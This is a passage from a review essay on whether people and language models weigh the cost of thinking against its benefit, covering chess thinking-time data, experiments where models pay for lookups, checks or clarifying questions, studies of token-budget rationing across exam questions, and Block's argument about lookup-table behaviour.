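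Experiments that change the cost of planning have given mixed results. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (2018), Kool, Gershman and Cushman mixed trials that required one choice with trials that required two in a row. The available rewards were the same, but the longer trials required deeper planning. As predicted, people planned less at the start of the longer trials. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (2019) found instead that people tended to plan more as the task became more complex, unless they also faced high uncertainty. The two results need not conflict, because a more complex task can increase both the cost and the benefit of planning.

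The effect of time pressure is clearer but harder to explain. Keramati, Smittenaar, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum*, found that people looked fewer steps ahead when they had less time. Kool and colleagues object that people may simply have lacked the time to look further, rather than deciding that it wasn't worthwhile. An experimenter who cuts off a language model's reasoning at a token limit faces the same problem.

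### Thinking time in online chess

Thinking in chess uses up clock time, and a player who runs out loses. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues analysed 519 million moves from about 12.5 million games on the website Lichess. To measure the benefit of thinking in each position, they compared the move that the chess program Stockfish rated best after looking one move deep with the best move it found by searching to a depth of 15. The benefit was the difference between the two moves in the estimated chance of winning, and it was zero if deeper search didn't change the move.

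In all 11 time formats, players thought longer in positions where the benefit of thinking was greater. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their thinking time somewhat more.

Players can't know in advance whether deeper search will change their move, so the researchers also estimated the expected benefit of searching, which is high when several moves look similar in value and their true values are uncertain. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. It even predicted longer thinking in positions where deeper search would have led to the same move. However, the estimate used the deep search to judge how uncertain each move was, so it relied on some information that a real player lacks.

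The study also measured the price. Russek and colleagues calculated how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left, and so how much each second of thought reduced the chance of winning. The cost rose faster than the time spent and was higher when little time remained. They illustrate this with a simple formula, in which thinking for *t* seconds with *T* seconds on the clock costs a(t/T)^b, where *a* is positive and *b* is greater than 1. If thinking adds ΔU to the chance of winning, the longest time worth spending on it is

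t = T(ΔU/a)^(1/b)

With b = 2, quadrupling the benefit of thinking doubles the time worth spending, and so does doubling the time on the clock. Real players' times followed the same general pattern, levelling off as the benefit grew and running longer in slower formats. Harder decisions often take longer, which could explain the levelling off without any sensitivity to cost, but not the differences between formats.

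The details fit less well. Players moved fastest at the start and end of games and slowest in between, perhaps partly because they had prepared their openings, whereas the measured costs imply that they should speed up steadily as their time runs down. Their thinking time also depended on the format when the time left, the position's value and the benefit of thinking were all the same, though it should not have. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may store a usual thinking time for each level of benefit in each format.

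A player might recognise how much a position rewards thought but follow a learned time budget instead of comparing that benefit with the current price. In the terms used for AI systems, the player would combine a fresh estimate of benefit with a price-indexed rule. The researchers don't claim that players weigh costs and benefits explicitly. They mention a proposal by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths that people learn to predict the value of a computation from features of the situation, which would let them make the comparison without planning how to plan. A player's first few games in an unfamiliar time format would help to show whether the player follows a learned budget or makes the comparison, because the player would not yet have a usual thinking time for that format.

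## Do language models explore less when each step costs more?

The closest equivalent of a price shift for language models comes from tasks where they can gather information before answering. The model can test a guess, look something up or ask the user a question, and the prompt states the cost of each step, but the model's private reasoning is usually free. A model that adjusts its information gathering to these costs has weighed the cost of a lookup or a test. This doesn't show whether it also weighs costs when deciding to stop thinking.

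### Checking boxes for a prize

Ding and colleagues began with a game simple enough to solve exactly. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and each box has a known probability of containing it. The player can commit to a box, which ends the game, or check a box first. Every check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so each check reduces the prize more when γ is low.

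Suppose there are two boxes, and the likelier one holds the prize with probability q. Committing to that box immediately is worth q on average. One check always reveals where the prize is, so checking first is worth γ. The player should therefore commit immediately if q is above γ and check first if q is below it.

With more boxes, a failed check leaves some uncertainty. Checking the likeliest box is then worth

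γ(q + (1 − q)V)

where V is the value of playing on in the best way with the remaining boxes. V cannot exceed 1, so checking is worth at most γ, and the player should still commit whenever q is above γ. But committing can also be best when q is a little lower. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and a γ of 0.6, checking is worth 0.48 and committing 0.5. Ding and colleagues state the simple threshold as the rule, but they scored models against the full calculation.

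In one of the games, the boxes had probabilities of 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04, and γ was 0.2. Committing to the likeliest box is worth 0.68. If the player checks that box and finds it empty, the next likeliest has a probability of 0.28/0.32 = 0.875. Checking is therefore worth 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.19, so the player should commit. Checking is better only when γ is above 0.71, the switching point for this state.

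Qwen3-8B played 100 games with three boxes and discount factors between 0 and 1. The researchers had not trained it on the game.

| What the model had | Games matching the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no thinking | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, thinking | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no thinking | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and thinking | 94% | 0.625 |
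| Best possible policy | 100% | 0.649 |

A player who ignores the discount factor can still match the best policy fairly often. Always committing at once to the most likely box should match it in roughly 70% of games, given how the researchers drew the probabilities and discount factors. The 94% is well above that, so the model must have been responding to the discount factor. Without thinking, the model tended to check every box, and its 20% was far below what it would have got by always committing at once. In the game above, it checked the box with a 4% chance, then the one with a 68% chance, and then named the third, a plan worth about 0.05 on average.

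The 23% is harder to interpret, because the best policy uses probabilities that the model did not have. In the same game, the thinking model assumed that each box had a one in three chance. It calculated that guessing was worth 0.33 and checking 0.13, so it guessed. That comparison was correct given the available information, even if the guess was wrong. The low score in this condition therefore mostly reflects missing information.

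### Looking up a fact

In practical tasks, the model isn't told the probabilities. Ding and colleagues next gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 questions about little-known facts and let it look up a passage once before answering. A lookup multiplied the reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65.

The model answered 22.6% of the questions correctly without lookups and 57.8% when it always used them. If its chances on a question match these averages, a lookup is worthwhile at any factor above 0.226/0.578, or 0.39. At a factor of 0.5, the model should use a lookup only when its chance of answering correctly without one is below 29%.

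Without thinking, the model looked up 97.7% of the questions, and the price had almost no effect on how often it did so. With thinking, it looked up 61.4%, and the price still had only a weak effect. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned the price, and in those cases the decision usually depended on whether the model had thought of a plausible answer.

The model's confidence would not have helped much. When the researchers asked how likely it was to be right, its estimates were off by about 62 percentage points on average. Since it got fewer than a quarter of the questions right unaided, most of that error must have been overconfidence. Even a controller that weighed costs and benefits correctly would hardly ever have looked anything up if it relied on those estimates.

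The researchers then used the model's past results to correct the confidence figures, which reduced the average error to about 3 points. With the corrected figure in its prompt, the model now used more lookups when the penalty for each was small and fewer when it was large. Its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, too little to mean much on 1,000 questions, so the change in lookups is the better evidence.

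### Testing before running

The third task is the file-reading test from earlier, in which a coding agent can check details of a file's format or run its program straight away. The details are which character separates the columns, which kind of quotation mark the file uses and whether to skip the first line. The file's name gives hints about all three. Each check multiplies the reward by a factor between 0.5 and 1, and a run lowers the reward as much as half a check, one check, two checks or four checks would.

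Suppose that a check multiplies the reward by 0.75, and that the name makes the likeliest option for each detail 67% likely to be right. A guess at all three is then right 30% of the time. If a failed run reveals nothing else, the two obvious plans are worth:

| Cost of a run, in checks | Check all three, then run | Run first, check all three only if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
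| 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

An agent that weighs costs and benefits should often run its program first when runs are cheap, and check first when a run costs as much as four checks.

Qwen3-8B still checked first at every cost ratio after reinforcement learning on 1,400 such tasks, with a copy of each at all four ratios. Because it failed at ratios it had trained on, the researchers didn't need to test a held-out ratio to find the failure. The agent followed a fixed rule, at least in the order of its steps.

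Training may have had little opportunity to change this habit. The untrained model also checked first in every test task, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model tries. If almost none of its practice attempts began with a run, it had almost no evidence that running first could be worthwhile.

A small separate network produced the format estimates that helped other agents adapt. It used the file's name, and its top choice was right about two thirds of the time. The agent trained by reinforcement learning with these estimates earned reliably more than the one trained without them when a run cost half as much as a check or the same amount. The researchers found no reliable difference when a run cost two or four times as much as a check. This fits the table, in which checking first loses most when runs cost least.

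This agent had also trained at all four ratios, so it could have learned which order of steps suited each one. Better evidence comes from an agent that received the estimates but no training, which also became more cautious about running code as the cost of each run rose. Its prompt did help, though, by explaining how to convert a run's cost into checks and advising it to check when the expected benefit outweighed the cost.

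Further tests show that the trained agent relied on the estimates. When the researchers gave it confident but wrong estimates, it ran its program 2.26 times per task instead of 1.46, and its average reward fell from 0.269 to 0.203.

### Being able to compare costs and benefits, and doing so

Qwen3-8B can compare the value of a step with its price, but it usually does so only when it has room to reason and a usable estimate of the benefit. The prompt for the box game also included an instruction to balance gathering information against acting in time. The model's 94% in that game is therefore evidence that it can make such comparisons when prompted, but not that it routinely makes them without prompting.

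Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, tested the estimate and the comparison separately. In their game, the player sees a series of positions from 1 to 16, each with one of two labels, and has to predict later labels. Usually the labels follow a simple cut-off, with every position from some point upwards having the same label. Sometimes they follow a more complicated rule, and the player can pay once for a predictor that allows for such rules.

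The predictor is worth buying if its expected gain per round, multiplied by the number of rounds left, exceeds its price and no other option is better. For example, a gain of 0.3 points per round with 20 rounds left would justify a price of 4 points but not 8. Buying the predictor is the nearest published counterpart to paying a fee to start thinking, although the player pays nothing further per step.

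The researchers tested 13 versions of open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the prompt gave only the past labels, the price and the rounds left, the models' decisions hardly depended on the labels. In the OLMo 3 Instruct models, for example, the probability of buying differed by at most 0.01 between series with simple and complicated rules. Yet when the researchers asked for a label instead of a decision, the models' predictions had shifted towards the complicated rule at 53% to 65% of the points where buying was best. The models had picked up information relevant to the benefit of buying, but it hardly affected their decisions.

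Li and colleagues then added the expected gain per round to the prompt. Every model became more likely to buy as the gain rose, but the price made little difference for 11 of the 13. The researchers defined price sensitivity as 1 if doubling the price has the same effect as halving the gain, and 0 if the price has no effect. These 11 models scored between −0.28 and 0.22. When three models could reason before deciding, they scored between 0.85 and 1.12, close to the score of 1 expected from a model that fully compares price with gain.

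Reasoning did not supply the estimate of benefit, however. When the prompt left out the gain, only Qwen3-8B finished its reasoning within the token limit, and it still did not work out from the labels what the predictor would be worth. Both studies therefore suggest that the missing part is the estimate of benefit, at least in small models. The studies are not fully independent, since both used Qwen3-8B, but the other two reasoning models in Li and colleagues' test came from a different developer.

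A developer can also have a separate program make the decision instead of the language model. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one that decides how many tools from a ranked list an agent should receive. They prove that relevance alone is not enough to make this decision when tools differ in cost. Suppose one tool adds 0.6 to the value of the result and costs 3 units, while another adds 0.4 and costs 1. If each unit of cost is worth 0.3, only the second tool adds more than it costs, but a rule based on relevance would pick the first one before it. Qwen3-8B's habit of answering whenever it recalled a plausible fact has a similar flaw, because it doesn't take cost into account.

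In a live test on customer-service tasks, the program cut the number of information tools available to the agent from 7 to an average of 4.4, with a similar success rate. If such an agent used fewer tools after a price rise, the program would have caused the drop, and the language model might not have responded to the price at all.

### Costs that did not occur in training

Berant and colleagues trained a clarification assistant that has passed an easy test with new penalties. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy. From that score, they deducted 0, 2 or 20 points for asking a clarifying question, and 0.1, 0.7 or 5 points for each word of the answer.

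After training on AmbigQA, a set of partly ambiguous questions, the assistant asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when asking was free, 43% when it cost 2 points and 18% when it cost 20. At costs not used in training, the rate changed smoothly between the rates at neighbouring training costs. The assistant could be weighing costs against benefits, or it could have learned three rates and be interpolating between them. A cost above 100 points would be a harder test. Accuracy cannot rise by more than 100 points, so an assistant that weighed costs against benefits would never ask, but one that had learned a rate for "expensive" questions might still ask occasionally.

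The results for individual questions are less impressive than the averages. Berant and colleagues estimated, for each question, whether raising the cost from 0 to 20 should change the assistant's decision to ask. When the decision should have changed, the assistant changed it correctly in 45% of cases on AmbigQA and 62% on a set of questions about financial documents. It had learned to ask less often as the cost rose, but was much less reliable at judging when asking was still worthwhile. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the estimates, which came from a limited number of sampled conversations.

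The same study tested two commercial models without training them. As asking became more expensive, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, with its rate rising from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 34% to 22%, as it should, but the model gave several answers at once far too often. Gemini 3 Flash, released in 2025, is the newest commercial model in any of these experiments, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models now available. The improvement between the two Gemini versions is a reason not to assume that current models still fail.

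*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) also tests agents at values between those used in training. Its agents train with six different limits on steps or tool calls, and on AppWorld, one of its benchmarks, they then face limits in between. But steps within a limit carry no penalty, so an agent can learn to stay within it without judging whether one more step is worth taking.

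Li and colleagues tested prices outside the training range, but with small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which they trained from scratch on the label game. The training prices ran from 0.5 to 16, and within that range the networks' price sensitivity was between 0.91 and 0.96. The networks also did well with at least one combination of price and game length that was absent from training. On the researchers' logarithmic score, they lost 0.04 to 0.21 points per game relative to a near-optimal policy, while a rule that bought the predictor at a fixed level of evidence lost 0.68.

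At prices of 0.25 and 32, the networks' sensitivity fell to between 0.43 and 0.58. They bought the predictor less often at 0.25 than at 0.5, although a lower price should make it more attractive.

There are two plausible explanations. The networks may have learned which decisions suit which prices only within the range used in training. Or they may compare the gain with the price but misread prices outside that range. Their sensitivities held up in games longer than any in training, so they could extrapolate in one respect. An experimenter could try to separate the explanations by rescaling prices and scores together, so that a predictor can be cheap relative to the scores while its price stays within the training range. A network that compares gain with price on any scale should then buy the predictor more often.

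### Harder problems without a price

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, looked for the same kind of rationality without setting a price on computation. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen3 models a list of 3 to 16 on-off variables and the results of several trials. Two of the variables determined the outcome, and the model had to find them. It could test the possible pairs one by one, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that did not fit.

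Elimination works better for some logical rules than for others. Suppose the outcome depends on two of eight variables, which gives 28 possible pairs, and a trial with four variables on has a positive outcome. Only 6 pairs remain possible if the rule requires both variables in the pair to be on, but 16 remain if it requires exactly one to be on.

With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs one by one. They used elimination more as the number of variables grew. They used it less for the "exactly one" rule and its opposite, and Qwen3 hardly used it for those rules. Hu and colleagues argue that the models were sensitive to the difference between a strategy's benefit and the computation it required. They conclude that resource rationality, the efficient use of limited computation, emerges without any reward for saving computation.

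A system that weighed costs and benefits might produce this pattern, but so could any of the four controllers. Even a fixed rule can lead to different behavior for different types of question. For example, a model could have learned "eliminate when the list is long, unless the rule is 'exactly one'" from worked solutions in its training data. The longer responses to harder problems are equally ambiguous, since a procedure that checks every pair takes longer when there are more pairs.

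The researchers also didn't measure how demanding either strategy is for the model. They infer that where the models avoided elimination, it must have been too demanding, but this reasoning can make almost any choice look rational.

The task could still become a useful test if the experimenter penalized one of the strategies. For example, the model might lose a point for every pair it tests individually, while the variables, trials and logical rule stay the same. A model that weighs costs and benefits should then switch to elimination on shorter lists than before, and go back to testing pairs individually on those lists when the penalty ends. A model that has only learned which method suits which kind of problem would switch at the same length as before.

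## Do language models ration a shared budget by what each question is worth?

In the previous section's tests, the prompt stated the price of a step. When several questions share one budget, the prompt doesn't need to state a price, because using tokens on one question means giving up what they could have earned on the others. To weigh that tradeoff, a model needs some idea of how much it would gain by thinking about each question, which is harder than comparing one benefit with a stated number.

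### The hidden price of a token

Suppose an exam has three questions and a budget of 3,000 tokens. The model earns a question's points only if it spends at least the number of tokens shown. The last two columns show the same exam after the examiner swaps the point values of questions A and C.

| Question | Tokens needed | Points | Points per 1,000 tokens | Points after the swap | Points per 1,000 tokens after the swap |
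|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 4 | 1.3 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 2,000 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 4 |

Before the swap, a controller that weighs each question's points against the tokens it needs ranks the questions C, B, A. It has enough tokens to answer C and B for 21 points, whereas A would use the whole budget for 4. After the swap the ranking is A, C, B, and the controller should use the whole budget on A, which earns 15 points compared with 10 for the other two together. A model that always starts at the top of the page earns 4 points before the swap and 15 after it. Because 15 is the best possible score on the second exam, the examiner needs both versions to see that the model ignores the points.

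If the chance of a right answer rises gradually with more tokens, the controller can also split its tokens among questions. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the best split, one more token would earn the same amount on every question that gets any tokens. Economists call this amount the shadow price. Suppose three questions are worth 50, 100 and 200 points and follow the benefit curve of the running example, with k = 0.1. If they share 30 steps, the best split is 3.1, 10.0 and 16.9 steps, and the shadow price is 1.8 points per step. If they share only 15, the shadow price rises to 3.3. Thinking about the 50-point question earns at most 2.5 points per step, which is less than the shadow price, so that question gets no steps and the other two get 4.0 and 11.0. If points are moved from one question to another, the controller should move steps in the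 same direction.

Real benefit curves can start with a flat stretch. Wan and colleagues found that the accuracy of one small mathematics model stayed near zero until its reasoning reached a certain length, then rose sharply and levelled off. The first few hundred tokens on such a curve bring no benefit by themselves, so a controller has to evaluate the attempt as a whole and, when tokens are scarce, should abandon some hard questions completely. The researchers built a program that predicts where each question's curve starts to rise, finds the shadow price and sets a token limit for every question. When the budget was tight, this method achieved up to three times the accuracy of dividing the tokens equally. However, the program decides how to divide the tokens between questions, so the result doesn't show that the language model can do this itself.

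### Exams with reassigned points

In the exams described earlier, Fan and colleagues let the model ration its budget by skipping questions, returning to them or taking them in any order. They drew the questions from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and built 50 exams each of 5, 10 and 20 questions. They varied the points for the same questions, making them equal, random from 1 to 15, higher for harder questions or higher for easier ones. They also varied the order, which was random, easiest first or hardest first. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two larger models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

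The table shows the rank correlations between the number of tokens used on a question and the question's position, difficulty and points. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when two quantities are unrelated.

| Tokens spent, compared with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
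| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Models used less of the budget on later questions, especially in long exams, and a question's point value made very little difference. They also tended to work in the printed order, with a correlation of about 0.68 at every exam length. As exams grew, the models left more questions untouched. DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on an average of 4.5 questions in the ten-question exams and only 4.7 in the twenty-question exams.

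To see whether models at least picked the right questions, Fan and colleagues estimated each question's value per token. They had each model solve every question alone, with up to 40,960 tokens, and divided the question's points by the tokens the model used. Wrong answers counted as zero. If a model worked on six questions in an exam, the researchers compared them with the six highest in value per token. In ten-question exams with random points, the average overlap was 0.59, the same as choosing at random would give. The overlap with the earliest questions was 0.76.

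In one condition, the models were told that questions might need different amounts of reasoning and that they should plan their token use wisely. In the twenty-question exams, this instruction raised the share of questions on which the five smaller models did substantial work from 40% to 54%, but the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Spreading tokens more evenly is another rule that ignores what each question is worth.

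The pattern was even stronger outside mathematics. When four of the models predicted the output of short Python functions, they followed the printed order almost perfectly, and the number of tokens they used on a question was nearly unrelated to its point value.

### A rule that fits most of the results

Most of these results fit a fixed rule in which the model works on each question in order until it reaches an answer, and stops when the budget runs out. Such a model uses more of the budget on harder questions only because they take longer to answer.

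Fan and colleagues take the weaker link between tokens and difficulty in longer exams as a sign of such a reactive process. This is weak evidence, because a controller that compared costs and benefits would also abandon some hard questions as tokens became scarce, and so use relatively fewer tokens on them. The near-zero correlations with points and the chance-level overlap are better evidence against such a comparison.

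Following the printed order does not always lower scores. With five questions, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average with a shared budget than when each question had its own equal share. With twenty questions, all seven models scored lower than with equal shares, by 5 points on average. Models with equal shares also saw each question separately, so part of the difference could come from having other questions in the prompt.

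Some of the smaller models depart from the rule. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two DeepSeek models kept to the printed order and lost the 16 to 19 points mentioned earlier, but most of the others lost little. Qwen3-32B changed its working order when the points changed, even though the hardest questions still came first. The correlation between its working order and the printed order was 0.55 when hard questions carried the most points, 0.26 when all questions carried equal points and −0.25 when easy questions carried the most. Three of the other small models shifted in the same direction, but by less.

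This is the best sign in the study that points can affect what a model does first. It is not yet good evidence that models weigh points against tokens, because points had almost no effect on the average order of work when the researchers assigned them at random. A model might have learned to look for easy questions worth many points without working out how many points each one is worth per token.

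The token counts are also approximate. Each model wrote one continuous text for the whole exam, and the researchers assigned everything between two question labels to the earlier question. If a model names question 3 and then compares it with all the others, the comparison counts as work on question 3. Models often list every question at the start, so the researchers counted work as substantial only if a question received at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate passages. Including the brief mentions hardly changed the correlation with printed order. Still, attribution errors could hide a weak response to points. They don't affect the exam scores, so the loss on hard-first exams doesn't depend on them.

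A model that can't predict how many tokens each question will take may rank questions badly by value per token, but it should still put a 15-point question before a 1-point question. If its token estimates are the same for every question, the questions with the most points have the highest value per token. Ignoring the points would be easier to justify if the model estimated that its budget covered every question, because the order would then make no difference.

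### Plans that underestimate the cost

Tests of planning suggest that models underestimate how many tokens they will need to answer questions. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) gave models about 30 problems at a time. Before solving any, each model had to plan which problems to attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each. The total budget was half the tokens the same model had used when it attempted every problem separately. The study tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, on problems in mathematics, science, programming and other expert subjects.

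The researchers scored each plan against the earlier attempts in two ways. The first used the planned order but ignored the planned token amounts. The researchers went through the problems in that order, subtracted the tokens each had used before from the budget, and stopped when the next problem would exceed what was left. The mean score was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is the average for a random order and 1 is the best possible plan. The second way took the planned amounts into account, so a problem received no credit if the plan gave it fewer tokens than it had used before. The mean fell to −0.60.

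The gap between the two scores came mostly from giving problems too few tokens. The plans did this for 80% of the chosen problems, typically allotting a quarter of what the problem had used. When the researchers kept the chosen problems, their order and the total budget, but gave each problem its recorded token use plus 20%, they recovered 89% of the gap. Giving each problem an equal share instead recovered 57%. Shortfalls were just as common when the model had already solved every problem, so the models were not simply holding back tokens from problems they predicted they would fail.

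The second way of scoring is harsh, because a model with a smaller budget might find a shorter solution. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta told three models to try again and keep to their planned amounts. Accuracy rose slightly, but the models did so on only 6% to 37% of problems. A model's plan is therefore a poor guide to how much it will use.

The models ranked problems by token use slightly better than chance. In the pools of problems they had already solved, their plans put the problem that took fewer tokens first 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. Since every problem was worth one point, ranking problems from fewest tokens to most was the same as ranking them by value per token.

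Al Nazi and Roy Dipta made every problem worth the same number of points so that a model could not guess a problem's difficulty from its value. Random points, as in Fan and colleagues' exams, would also have prevented this, and would have tested whether models plan differently when the points change. With equal points, the study measures only how well models estimate costs and their chances of success.

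### Stronger models

The commercial models in that study were small or inexpensive ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fan and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and four Chinese models. In each test, six problems shared one budget, either 20% or 80% of what the model used without a limit. The problems came from mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, and the models worked either with or without tools.

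For comparison, the researchers recorded how often each model solved each problem when given it alone with different budgets, then calculated the best way to divide the shared budget. The calculated division did better than the model in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting, and tied in the other. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' mistakes, because the calculation used the results of the separate attempts, including lucky ones, so even a model that rationed perfectly would probably fall short.

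The effect of position does not depend on that calculation. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first with both budgets, even though the researchers placed the problems in random order. With the tighter budget, the models used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of 17%.

Models usually came closer to the best division when they had tools. There, the budget limited actions instead of tokens, and the model received a running count of how many remained. With the looser budget, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 4.85 of six mathematics problems, compared with 5.02 for the best division. With the tighter budget, it solved 2.24 programming problems, compared with 3.56. GPT-5.5 solved 1.80 abstract problems with the tighter budget, compared with 4.92. So a strong model can ration well on some tasks and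 badly on others.

Better information about which problems would benefit from more work seems to help models divide a shared budget. Wang and colleagues made three models take one action on every problem before taking a second on any. This raised programming scores for all three (DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 2.60 to 4.10) but had mixed effects in the other subjects. The researchers suggest that a first attempt at a program is informative because compiling and testing it shows how close it is to working. If so, the models lacked an estimate of the benefit of further work, as Qwen3-8B did when the price was explicit.

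All the problems were worth one point, so even Claude's best results are not evidence that it responds to value. Every set also had three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, so a fixed way of working could happen to suit that mix.

Two other benchmarks suggest that generally capable models may still ration poorly. *AllocBench* (2026) tests whether agents build reusable tools, which take resources to build but reduce the resources needed for later tasks. Frontier models could divide a budget well in an abstract problem but failed to do so when they had to decide which tools to build. *BAGEN* (2026) found a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how often models completed tasks and how well they predicted whether a task would fit its budget.

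None of the studies by Fan, Al Nazi, Wang and their colleagues included the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. No published test of a model as strong as Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have reassigned points among the questions.

### Training a model to skip questions

Developers can also train a model to ration a shared budget. *ROI-Reasoning* trains a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to decide whether each problem is worth attempting. Before starting a problem, the model writes a label that either predicts the length of the solution (short, medium or long) or marks the problem as one to skip.

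Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates its own correct solutions, with labels that match their real length, and learns to skip problems it failed on every attempt. In the second, it practises on sets of three problems that share a budget of 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning rewards an answer only if it is correct and its label accurately predicted its length.

The researchers also tested the model on longer sets of problems and on the unfamiliar budgets mentioned earlier. With the hardest problems early in the set and a total of 512 tokens, the trained model solved an average of 0.93 out of three problems, compared with 0.15 for the original model. A version that learned from correctness alone, without labels, solved slightly more problems than the full method at the training budget (1.19 against 1.12) but clearly fewer at 512 tokens (0.68 against 0.93).

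But the number in the prompt was always 1,024 during the second stage, so nothing in that stage trained the model to adjust to a different number. The model could have learned to write short solutions and skip the hardest problems, which also helps when fewer tokens are available.

Two details fit that explanation. When the budget fell from 1,024 to 512 tokens on the sets with hard problems early, accuracy on the first two problems hardly changed (from 10% to 11%, and from 41% to 39%), while accuracy on the third fell from 61% to 43%. This pattern would appear if the model used tokens as before and ran out. If it had adjusted to the smaller budget, it should have saved more tokens for the third problem, which was often the easiest. And when the budget rose from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the share of problems solved stayed at about 38%. The model may not have used the extra tokens, or the remaining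 problems may have been too hard for it at any length. Knowing how many tokens it used at each budget would help distinguish these explanations.

The model also never had to consider how much a problem was worth. The researchers gave 3 points for the hardest problem, 2 for the next and 1 for the easiest, but they applied these points to answers that the model had already written. They could test whether the model responds to value by putting the points in the prompt and raising them for a problem that it usually skips but sometimes solves. A model that compares costs and benefits should start to attempt that problem once it is worth enough points.

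## What does a passed test show about the mechanism inside?

A system that passes the test with a new price is not following a fixed rule. If it also passes the stakes test, its budgets depend on more than the price. Passing the test with slow questions rules out the use of one stored benefit curve for every question of that type. Passing the fee test rules out a controller that weighs only the next step.

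But any finite set of tests has a finite set of right answers, and a large enough table could hold them all.

### A table that passes every test

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour, whatever a judge typed. Its programmers first list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. At each turn, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next sentence from it. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

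A table of thinking budgets would be far smaller than a table of conversations. With 100 prices, 100 levels of stakes, 100 fees and 1,000 types of question, it would have a billion entries and fit on a phone. If its maker had worked out the best budget for each entry, a system using the table would pass every test that used those values. The maker would have compared the costs and benefits while filling in the table.

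One reply is that real systems have limited storage. Block considers an estimate that his machine would need about 10^1500 strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. Someone who suspects that an actual language model is using a table can't give the same answer, because an actual model has to fit in a computer.

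Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle but argues that a test can still rule out memorisation in practice. The judge draws inputs at random from a very large set, so a table of memorised answers that covers only a small part of the set will usually fail. Shieber calculates that a system that can handle fewer than half of all possible inputs has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of getting more than 75 out of 100 random ones right. A blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), summarises a later calculation, based on the physical limits on storing and moving information, that a memorising machine could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds.

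An experimenter can also make the set of price tests unmanageably large. Suppose each of 60 possible steps has one of ten prices, and the system sees the whole list of prices before it starts. There are 10^60 such lists, so no table could cover a noticeable share of them. A system that does well on 100 lists drawn at random must be using something more compact than a table.

A system that passes could still be using a simple rule. For example, a rule based on the average price might do well on most random lists, so the experimenter should include lists on which it does badly. The logarithmic rule n = 10 ln(5/c) is more compact than any table and gives the best budget at every constant price. A version that includes the stakes R, n = 10 ln(0.05R/c), also passes the stakes tests. Compactness therefore rules out large tables but not short formulas.

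New forms of charge, such as a one-off fee or a ceiling, help with both, because whoever prepared the table or formula may not have foreseen them. Block discusses a similar weakness in his machine, which could not talk about events after its programmers finished the list. He replies that a person can be intelligent without knowing the news. That reply does not apply to a price test, because the prompt explains the new charge. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's verbal behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Similarly, the behaviour of a system that relied on a table of budgets would reveal the table when the charge took a form it did not cover.

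The strength of this evidence depends on how new the charge is to the model. Language models learn from text that includes textbook problems about fixed costs and price ceilings, so a model might recall that a fee matters only in deciding whether to start. If it applies that rule to an estimate of its own gain from thinking, it is still comparing costs and benefits, wherever it learned the rule. Shieber's calculation applies only within the forms of charge that the experimenter has thought of, because nobody can draw at random from all possible forms.

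### Reading the benefit from the switching price

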